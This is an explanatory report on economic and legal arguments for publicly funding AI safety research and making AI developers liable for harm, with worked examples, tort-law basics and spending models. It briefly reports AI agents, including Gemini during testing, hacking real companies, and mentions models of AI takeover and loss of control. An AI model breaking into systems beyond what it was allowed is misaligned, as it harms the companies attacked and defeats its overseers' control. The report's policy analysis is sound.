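# Public funding of AI safety research and liability for AI developers

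## The two proposals and the problems they answer

Technical AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, how to make them withstand misuse, and how to test them reliably. It excludes work on law and policy, and it differs from capability research, which makes AI systems more capable rather than safer. Governments can fund safety research, as they fund research in medicine or physics. They can also decide, through legislation and the courts, when a company that supplies an AI system is liable, meaning that it must pay for the harm the system causes. Many people who worry about advanced AI want governments to do both.

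Events in 2026 have made the liability proposal urgent. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with access to websites and accounts, have broken into real companies' computers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Google revealed its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in two days of October, adding to a dozen earlier complaints from one advocacy group and a suit by Florida. Members of Congress have proposed several liability bills, including one on hacking by agents (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*) and a draft that would help third parties sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls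 out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

Both proposals appear in *Policymaking in the Pause*, a policy brief the Future of Life Institute published in April 2023. The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. A month earlier, it had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their riskiest and most resource-intensive experiments for at least six months. The brief set out what governments could do in the meantime, whether or not the companies paused. Of its seven recommendations, the fourth covered liability and the sixth research funding. The others covered outside audits, access to computing power, national AI agencies, model leaks and AI-generated content.

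The institute's liability proposal addressed the difficulty of deciding who is at fault when an AI system causes harm. Developers do not fully understand how their systems will perform, the systems can go on learning after sale, and customers use them in ways nobody foresaw. The fault might lie with the system's developer, the company that deployed it, its owner or its user. The institute wanted, at a minimum, strict liability for some developers, meaning that they would pay for harm however careful they had been. The rule would cover developers of general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, and of systems likely to serve functions on which people's wellbeing or rights depend.

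It also proposed joint and several liability for developers and the companies that deploy their systems, where the developer had expressly or implicitly authorised the deployment. This means an injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves.

The institute's reasoning does not quite match its proposed rule of strict liability. It described the aim as a financial cost for companies that fail to exercise "necessary diligence", but strict liability also applies to careful companies. The institute may have doubted that courts could judge diligence in such a new technology, but it did not make that argument.

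The institute proposed public research funding because it believed private companies invest too little in making AI safe. It compared nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate that about 100 full-time researchers worldwide were working to make AI safe and keep it in line with human intentions. The institute said this count was probably a lower bound, and because it dates from early 2023, it doesn't show the size of the field now. The institute added that leading companies had recently shrunk or closed their "responsible AI" teams. In its view, governments had done little to fill the gap. The US National Science Foundation had set up AI research institutes across many disciplines, but none worked specifically on the large-scale risks of powerful systems.

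So the institute asked for a significant increase in public funding, without naming a sum, in three areas. Alignment research looks for technical ways to make AI systems learn and act on the intentions and values their makers mean them to have. Robustness and assurance research aims to produce systems that perform reliably in unexpected circumstances and to let operators check that they do. Interpretability research tries to make a model's internal workings understandable, so that people can judge whether to trust its output. The institute gave a number only for national AI laboratories, which were then just an idea. It proposed that if governments built them, at least 25 percent of the resources should go to technical safety projects.

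A year later, 25 researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also proposed both policies in the journal *Science*. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. On liability, it asked for less than the institute had. It proposed a rule closer to liability for carelessness, under which governments would hold developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, accountable for harms that the developers could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. People who support both policies can therefore still disagree about the liability rule.

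### Risks that fall on outsiders

Each proposal addresses a different market failure. The case for liability rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it. *Externalities* (Helbling 2017) uses pollution as the example of a harmful externality. The polluter considers its own costs and profits but not its neighbours' health care bills, so it produces too much.

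An early release of an AI model can have the same structure. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from releasing a model now, and the untested model has a 10 percent chance of causing $800 million of harm to people outside the company. The expected harm, the chance multiplied by the size, is $80 million. The developer could first spend $20 million on a test that finds and fixes most of the trouble and cuts the chance to 1 percent. In millions of dollars, and leaving aside whatever users gain from the model, its choices look like this:

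| Choice | Developer's gain if it pays for no harm | Expected harm to outsiders | Developer's expected gain if it pays for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | 80 | −30 |
| Test, then release | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that does not have to pay for the harm it causes will release its system now, even though the expected harm to outsiders exceeds its own gain. This can happen without anyone at the company being malicious or badly informed. If the developer must pay for all the harm, testing before release becomes the best choice both for it and for society as a whole.

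Economists' usual remedy is to make whoever causes a harm pay for it. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed doing so with a tax equal to the harm, and one could imagine a similar tax on AI risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) explains why he prefers liability. A tax suits carbon dioxide because economists can put a rough price on a tonne of it, while nobody can trace a particular climate harm to a particular emission. With AI, he expects that a government would struggle to measure how much risk a company's decision adds, but that investigators will often be able to trace a harm, once it has happened, to a particular system and the people responsible for it.

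### Methods that every rival can use

The case for public funding rests on the idea of a public good, which is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which people cannot easily be excluded. National defence is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Scientific ideas usually qualify too, because once a theory is published, it is hard to stop anyone from using it, and one person's use doesn't limit another's.

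Suppose nobody has invented the test in the table. Inventing it would cost $150 million, and over the coming years it would be worth $100 million to each of two rival developers. The test is worth inventing because their combined gain would be $200 million. If they split the cost equally, each comes out $25 million ahead. But if one developer pays alone, it loses $50 million, while its rival reads the published method and gains $100 million without paying. Each developer does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and nobody invents the test. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The figures follow an example in the encyclopedia about two people and a radio station.

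A developer could keep its test secret. The test would then no longer be a public good, and the developer might recover more of its cost, but the rival's models would be released untested. Patents are another way to keep the gains from an invention, but Helbling notes that property rights are harder to assign over basic research, so subsidies may be necessary there. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) studies how well the idea of a public good fits AI safety, using lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

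Public goods and externalities are related because producing a public good benefits others. When a developer releases a system too early, other people bear some of the harm, so developers will make too many such releases without intervention. Too few developers will invent safety tests, because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm others and subsidising those that benefit them.

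### Why one remedy does not do the work of the other

Even strong liability would not make public funding unnecessary. It gives a company a reason to pay for research that prevents harm from its own systems, but it does not repay the company for harm it helps its rivals avoid. Suppose full liability is already in force, and the $100 million that the test is worth to each developer consists entirely of damages it would no longer have to pay. Each developer would still save only $100 million by inventing a test that costs $150 million, so each would still prefer to wait for the other to invent it.

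Public money alone fails for a different reason. Even if the government pays the $150 million and publishes the test, a developer must still spend $20 million to run it. If the developer pays for none of the harm it causes, it has no financial reason to run the test, because skipping it leaves the developer with $50 million instead of $30 million.

Weil makes the same division at the end of his essay. He calls the risk that developers impose on others the core market failure in AI, and he proposes liability to address it. He treats alignment and safety research as a separate public-goods problem, for which he suggests prizes, other subsidies and direct government investment. Liability is central to his approach, and funding supplements it. He adds that competitive racing between companies may be a further problem that neither description fully captures.

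The two proposals partly overlap. Weil expects strict liability to prompt some safety research, because a company that pays for harm whatever precautions it took has a reason to look for precautions nobody has discovered yet. That seems right for any method worth more to the company than it costs to invent. If the test had cost $90 million, one developer would have gained by inventing it alone. Public funding matters most for research whose benefits are large but spread across many companies.

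### How a tort claim works

Liability for AI harm falls mostly under tort law, the civil law that lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. For example, a patient can sue a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges developed many of its principles case by case.

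A pharmacy chain might put a chatbot on its website that runs on another company's model. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a drug, and she ends up in hospital. The company that trained and released the model is the developer, the pharmacy chain is the deployer because it put the model to use in a service, and the customer is the user. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers its own models to the public through ChatGPT. The customer, as plaintiff, might sue the pharmacy, the developer or both, as defendants. Her lawyers might also look at other companies involved, such as the cloud provider, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists among the parties that might share responsibility.

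The commonest kind of claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The customer would have to prove four things:

- The defendant owed her a duty of care. This duty does not depend on a contract. A company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, explains. It therefore reaches the outsiders in the early-release example, who never agreed to anything.
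- The defendant breached the duty, perhaps by releasing the model without checking its advice on medicines.
- The breach caused the injury. She would not have been hurt without it, and the link between the two was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury.
- She suffered damage of a kind the law recognises. Physical injury and damage to property count. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.

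She has to show only that her claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true, which a second Lawfare article gives as the usual civil standard. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is higher. Under strict liability she would not have to prove the breach, so the Future of Life Institute's proposal would matter a great deal to developers. Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is currently the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them in the United States.

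If she wins, the court orders the defendant to pay compensatory damages for the harm she suffered. In the Congressional Research Service's example, someone who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage may owe the owner $3,000. Compensation can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to value in money. If the defendant behaved especially badly, the court may also award punitive damages, within limits set by statutes and the Constitution.

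Compensation comes after the harm, but to work as a safety measure, liability has to influence a company earlier, when it is deciding whether to test a model before release. Weil points out that this decision depends on what the company expects to pay rather than on any actual award. In the table above, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, but in practice some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case. With the same figures, testing first is more profitable only if the developer expects to pay for more than about 28 percent of the harm. If it expects to pay for 10 percent, releasing the untested model leaves it with $42 million on average, compared with about $29 million if it tests first.

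## Why companies may underinvest in safety research

The argument for spending public money on safety research has four premises:

1. When one developer pays for a safety finding, its rivals can use the finding too.
2. Much of the cost is fixed, and the developer must pay it before seeing any return.
3. Companies therefore fund less safety research than society would want, especially exploratory research.
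4. Governments can fill the gap without doing more harm than good.

Someone could accept the first three and still oppose public funding, because a government might do even worse than the market.

### Findings that rivals can use

Economists made this argument about research in general long before anyone applied it to AI. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that nobody can predict where the results of basic research will be useful, so the company that pays for it may have no use for the results while companies in other industries do. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a company can't easily sell what it learns, because a buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no reason to pay afterward. Arrow expected markets to spend too little on research, especially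 on basic research.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen later measured the effect in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using two decades of data on American companies. One company's research helped others that worked with similar technology, but it took sales from competitors. They estimated that the benefits outweighed the lost sales, and that society's return on corporate research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. Their figure covers corporate research of every kind, so it doesn't show how far AI safety findings spread.

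*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the benefits of safety research spread widely. Economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets, and safety research produces mostly intangible ones. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and proposes that governments make some insurance compulsory, so he has an interest in finding that the market fails, though he also calls public grants essential. His claim fits some safety research better than others. A published method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon can be used on any developer's model, while a repair to one company's internal software helps only that company.

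Suppose a research project costs $10 million and its result would be worth $6 million to each of five developers. In millions of dollars, the outcomes are:

| Who pays | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each developer that does not pay | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
| One developer | −4 | 6 | 20 |
| Two developers | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All five developers | 4 | – | 20 |
| The government | −10 | 6 | 20 |

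The project is worth doing whoever pays, but no developer acting alone will fund it. The table also leaves out the benefit to the public if the research makes accidents less likely.

The developers could agree to share the cost, at $2 million each. Trout describes how this worked for American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, but he calls such cooperation the exception. The free-rider problem makes this hard for AI developers too, though a handful of them might cooperate more easily than a large industry would. The case for public money is weaker wherever they do.

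### Costs that come before any return

A developer pays for a research project once, however many customers it has. Trout draws on economic models in which this makes competition bad for safety research. As competition increases, each company has fewer sales from which to recover the fixed cost. In the example, the project costs $10 million and its result is worth $30 million to the industry. If two developers shared the market instead of five, the result would be worth $15 million to each, and either would gain by paying for the whole project itself.

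The evidence for this effect is limited. Trout reports that one early study found more investment in pollution control in industries dominated by a few companies, but that later work contradicted it. He thinks opposing forces may explain the mixed results. Competition can also increase research spending, because the company that moves first may gain a lasting lead. Whether safety research benefits from such a race depends on how its returns compare with those of other research.

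Some safety costs rise with model use. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure refers to extra computing on top of the model use that OpenAI monitors, not to a fifth of the company's resources, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains. OpenAI pays this cost again whenever a monitored model runs, so a research grant would not cover it. A grant could pay for inventing a cheaper monitor, which every developer could then use.

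### What companies pay for themselves

Trout accepts that companies already have a reason to pay for a good deal of safety research, because customers want models that work. Language models often present false statements as fact, for example, which puts off customers in fields such as finance, and a developer that solved the problem would win business from its rivals. He expects competition to produce plenty of research on frequent accidents that customers notice. It may even produce too much, if companies duplicate each other's work to take each other's customers.

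He also counts much of the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback as routine improvement. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones people prefer. Companies have refined the method extensively, and it remains central to their products. Public money for further small refinements would probably pay for work that companies would do anyway.

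Trout expects companies to underinvest in two overlapping areas. One is research on rare catastrophes, which gives a company no reliable advantage over its rivals because customers may never see the benefit. The other is exploratory research that may need a scientific breakthrough, such as designing AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe. He also points to young fields with room for basic discoveries: methods for safely using an AI system that its developer does not trust, tests for dangerous capabilities, and studies of what happens inside a model.

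His evidence that companies neglect such work is suggestive but not strong. He cites news reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, though such work may have continued elsewhere in the company. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. The respondents were informed, but they did not have to say what they would give up for it.

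Companies' own statements are more direct evidence. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prepared a prospectus before selling shares to the public in 2026. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that in it the company called the returns on its safety investments unclear and said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. So a company that presents itself as unusually committed to safety faces the trade-off the theory predicts.

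Competition may reduce long-term research of every kind. Ten current and former OpenAI employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to improving ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. The dispute was not specifically about safety, and a company could spend heavily on foundational research but little on safety.

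### How much AI research is about safety

Estimates of safety's share of AI research depend heavily on how safety is defined. *How we define AI safety tools*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains that the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it. ETO therefore wrote its own definition. Its report *The state of global AI safety research* put safety at about 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022. People still quote that figure, although the field has since grown quickly.

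Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as AI safety. They put discrimination and privacy under AI ethics, and the reliability of narrower systems in a separate category. They chose this definition because it matches the one in developers' safety policies, which they criticise for leaving out racism and other harms to people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a similar method on 55,794 papers from three large machine learning conferences. Its 2026 figures cover only two of the three, because the third had not yet taken place.

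*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a broader category, "safety & reliability", and compared it only with papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Both choices raise the share. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic measured computing power instead of papers.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
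| ETO | AI research articles | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Papers at ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at two conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Universities' papers on generative AI | 2020–March 2025 | 14% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Companies' papers on generative AI | 2020–March 2025 | 20% |
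| Soni | Anthropic's computing power for AI research | One week in July 2026 | 6% |

Changing the definition of safety research can change these numbers a lot. Silva and Oduro found almost as many ethics papers as safety papers in 2025, and counting both would have raised the share from 6.4 to about 12 percent. The growth is easier to trust than the level, because each conference count used the same definition every year. Silva and Oduro found that the share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, and the share at the three machine learning conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019.

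Most of these papers are not about the catastrophes that worry Trout. In Silva and Oduro's count, nearly three quarters covered how models work internally, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers studied deception by models, control of untrusted systems, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. This fits the idea that exploratory work on rare disasters gets little attention, but counts this small are unreliable. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 55 at fewer conferences. The second count also covered 2019 and 2026, which may explain part of the difference. Counts of conference papers also miss much of the field, since safety researchers often publish in reports, blog posts and workshops.

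The growth in papers also doesn't show that developers are spending more, because most of it came from researchers without links to the leading AI companies or the other safety organisations and funders on the same project's list. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the project could retrieve, only 150 had such a link.

Anthropic's 6 percent is the most informative figure on company spending, though it comes from one week at one company. Among research projects carried out by AI, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic counted computing that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so it may have understated safety's share. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went to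 safety, the amount was about $360 million in six months, not counting salaries. The true sum could be quite different because the two sources may define research computing differently. The prospectus gave no figure for safety research.

None of these shares alone shows underinvestment, since a small share of a very large budget might be enough. Whether it is enough depends on what further research would achieve. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a model of extinction risk, that the world spends far too little.

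### Safety research that makes models more capable

Public funding of safety research could do harm if the research speeds up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 models follow users' intentions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made models better behaved and much more useful, which helped turn them into popular products.

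According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. Researchers may need advanced models to study the dangers of advanced models. But the claim also suits a company that earns its money from more powerful models, and it does not show that every safety project makes AI more powerful.

Companies can usually profit from research that makes a model more useful, so they will often pay for it themselves. A public funder that avoids such research does less to accelerate AI and is less likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway. Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour are therefore better candidates for public funding than training methods that make a model more helpful, although developers can also use these tests to guide improvements to their models.

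Funding also gives companies an incentive to relabel ordinary capability research as safety. People who want to limit the computing power that companies spend on capabilities face the same problem, and two proposals from November 2026 address it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful work as capability research, because they consider it worse to miss work that accelerates AI than to include work that doesn't. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each computing job for auditors to check. They argue that with extra safeguards the error could stay at about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

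Nobody has shown that this would work in practice. But grant funders have an easier task than auditors, who must classify everything a company does. Funders can reject any project whose purpose is unclear and require published results from the rest. The danger is greater with a general subsidy, such as a tax credit for safety spending, because the company decides what counts as safety.

### Whether public money replaces private money

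If a government pays for a project that a developer was about to fund, the developer saves the cost and society gets no extra research. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), David, Hall and Toole reviewed 35 years of research on this kind of displacement in other fields and found that about a third of the studies reported it. They also criticised the studies' methods. Governments often choose promising companies that might have increased their research spending anyway, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded companies could wrongly credit the grants with the increase.

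Two studies of the same American programme, which gives research grants to small businesses, reached very different conclusions. Wallsten, in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000), found that companies cut their own research spending by a dollar for each dollar they received. Howell, in *Financing Innovation* (2017), used rankings of applicants to the Department of Energy's part of the programme to compare companies just above the cut-off for a grant with those just below it, which should have been similar in other ways. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 percent to 19 percent. Howell's method deals more convincingly with the problem that companies that win grants may have differed from the others beforehand. But the two results could both be true, because Howell measured money from outside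 investors and Wallsten measured what companies spent themselves.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen examined larger sums in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), using data on industries in wealthy countries. They relied on changes in military research budgets, which usually reflect defence needs rather than how promising an industry's ideas are. A 10 percent increase in publicly funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in companies' own research spending in the same industry. On this evidence, public money more often attracts private money than replaces it.

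Some public funding for AI safety could raise pay instead of increasing research, because the field depends on a small number of specialists. Goolsbee, in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), found that much of the increase in American public research spending went into higher pay for existing scientists. He calculated that ignoring this effect may overstate the benefits of the spending by 30 to 50 percent. If a government hires safety researchers away from AI companies, total research may barely change. Funding that trains new researchers or draws them from other fields avoids much of this problem but takes longer to produce results.

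Governments may also pick poor projects. The best evidence on their judgement comes from medicine. Li and Agha, in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where panels of scientists score proposals. Among the funded projects, those with better scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after they accounted for the applicants' past records. So expert panels can recognise promising research to some extent. Panels judging AI safety might do worse, since researchers in this young field still disagree about which problems matter most.

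Governments don't need every project they fund to succeed. In the example of the five developers, a project costs $10 million and is worth $30 million if it succeeds, so a government that funded many such projects would break even if a third of them succeeded and the rest produced nothing. If raising each dollar in tax cost the economy a further 30 cents, 43 percent would have to succeed. The required share would be higher still if developers would have paid for some of the successful projects themselves.

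## How much safety research is worth paying for

A government could accept that companies underfund safety research and still not know whether to spend $100 million or $100 billion. The economist Charles Jones tried to work out the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He defines existential risk as the chance that AI kills everyone, either because someone uses it to make a weapon such as an engineered virus or because people lose control of it. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what share of national income people should spend on reducing this risk.

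### Jones's rule

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and efforts to reduce the risk. They should keep moving money to those efforts until another dollar would do them just as much good if they consumed it. This gives a rule:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of remaining life

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, and 1 − s is the share left for consumption. The three factors on the right are:

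- The elasticity of risk with respect to spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses 0.01 as a low value. With that value, 1 percent more spending would cut a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent.
- The risk itself. Jones uses a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next two decades.
- The value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. American agencies use about $10 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

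Under the rule, spending is at its best level when the cost of a small increase equals its benefit. If spending rises by 1 percent, the cost is 1 percent of s, and the benefit is the resulting fall in the risk multiplied by what people's lives are worth to them.

Multiplying Jones's low values gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend at least about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, so 1.8 percent is about $560 billion.

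The sum is so large because people value their lives highly. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones gives no weight to future generations, so someone who cares only about people alive today can accept this argument. Some other arguments about extinction depend on the trillions of people who might never be born.

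### Results of the full model

The quick calculation treats the three factors as fixed, but they change as spending rises, and Jones's full model accounts for this. In its baseline case, the danger comes after ten years, and the risk is 1 percent without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. This would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

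| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
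| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, choosing the values at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 percent for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations, but zero in 33 percent.

Spending nothing is best when the risk is so small, or money reduces it so little, that even the first dollar isn't worth spending. With the other baseline values unchanged, Jones's equations give zero spending if the risk is below about 0.24 percent, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk. So a modest change in the assumptions can lower the best level of spending from several percent of GDP to zero.

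The 8.1 percent average depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not a recommended budget. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. A government also has to choose one sum without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth.

### What the model leaves open

The main weakness is that Jones assumes how well spending works, calling his elasticity of 0.01 plausible without measuring it. In the baseline case of the full model, the elasticity is 0.275 at the best level of spending, more than 27 times as high. This explains the entire increase from 1.8 to 15.8 percent, because the other two factors are lower in the full model than in the quick calculation. The effectiveness of spending matters as much here as the size of the risk and is even less well known, though arguments about AI focus mostly on the size of the risk.

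The model also covers much more than research. Jones's main comparison is with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Most of that loss came from people working, travelling and shopping less. For AI, the equivalent would include income that people give up by developing it more slowly, as well as the cost of protecting against engineered viruses. The model cannot show whether research deserves most of the money or only a small part of it. The total also includes whatever companies already spend on safety.

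A research field can also absorb only so much money at once. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 of them. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since, but nobody could expand it to that size quickly without hiring people with little relevant training and funding much weaker projects. Jones's model leaves out this problem because it treats the whole period as one step, so a dollar spent in the first year is as effective as a dollar spent in the last.

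To set a research budget, it helps to value small reductions in the chance of extinction. At $10 million per life, cutting that chance by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to the roughly 340 million Americans. A $10 million research project would be worth its cost if it cut the chance by about three in a billion. This threshold is so low that it suggests funding every project with a realistic chance of helping. But nobody can measure a change that small, so funders would have to rely on expert judgement to tell good projects from useless ones.

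### Paying to remove the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers because they instead calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk completely. They consider a future in which AI does every economically valuable task better than people and has taken over the most important decisions. In that future, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction at the moment of takeover.

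Fast growth partly explains this result. The calculation assumes that the economy would then grow by 30 percent a year, so people who kept only an eighth of their consumption would be about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. With growth of 5 percent, they would still give up 71 percent of their consumption.

Someone who shares the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 0.01 percent would pay far less today than the figure of at least 10 percent of consumption that Growiec and Prettner misleadingly give for that view. They match LeCun's estimate by assuming that an AI takeover is very unlikely, but the 10 percent is what people would pay if a takeover were certain and the chance of extinction after it were about 2 percent.

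Their results also depend on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. If it declines slowly, society should accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in return for 30 percent growth. If it declines faster, which they consider more realistic, society should accept at most a 0.28 percent chance. The payments above assume the slower decline. With the faster decline, people would give up almost everything they consume to remove the risk.

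These figures are the most that people would pay for complete safety, which nobody can provide. They support spending large sums given the stakes, but they are a poor guide to a research budget because they leave out what research can achieve. Jones does account for this, though he has to guess the numbers.

### A third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but they avoided such calculations. They argued that the stakes are high and that a third would be comparable to what companies and public funders spend on making AI more capable. The same argument could support a quarter or a half.

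Their case for spending more is stronger than their case for the exact share. They argued that developers cannot solve safety problems just by training bigger models, and that researchers had done comparatively little work on many of them. Early work in a neglected field often achieves more than later work. They also admitted that nobody knows whether technical research can solve the problems in time.

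A fixed share has a practical advantage over a fixed sum because safety research grows along with the research that creates the danger. A company that doubles its research on more capable systems must also double its safety research. But relabelling is a problem here too, because "safety and ethical use" covers much more than technical AI safety research, including work on bias and on representing the values of different populations. Under a narrower definition, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing, so reaching a third would mean using more than five times as much.

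### Who gives up the computing power

More money doesn't immediately produce more safety research if other work is already using the computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks which uses should get less so that safety research can have more. He models one developer that initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. He assumed this split, though he compares it with figures from real companies.

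The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this time, while limiting how much service customers lose and how late new models arrive.

If the computing power for safety research comes from customers' share, they get less service now, but new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models and for the end of development, when the half of the computing power used for capability research becomes available. But slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives.

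Gan finds that the better source depends on how much customers gain when development finishes. The table shows how much each source reduces risk for the same loss of service, in the model's own units:

| What happens when development finishes | Customers' share of computing power afterwards | Risk reduction if customers pay | Risk reduction if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed computing power | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
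| Customers can use none of it | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the first case, delay harms customers a lot, so it is better to take computing power from them now. In the second, delay harms them little, so some should come from capability research too. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5 percent.

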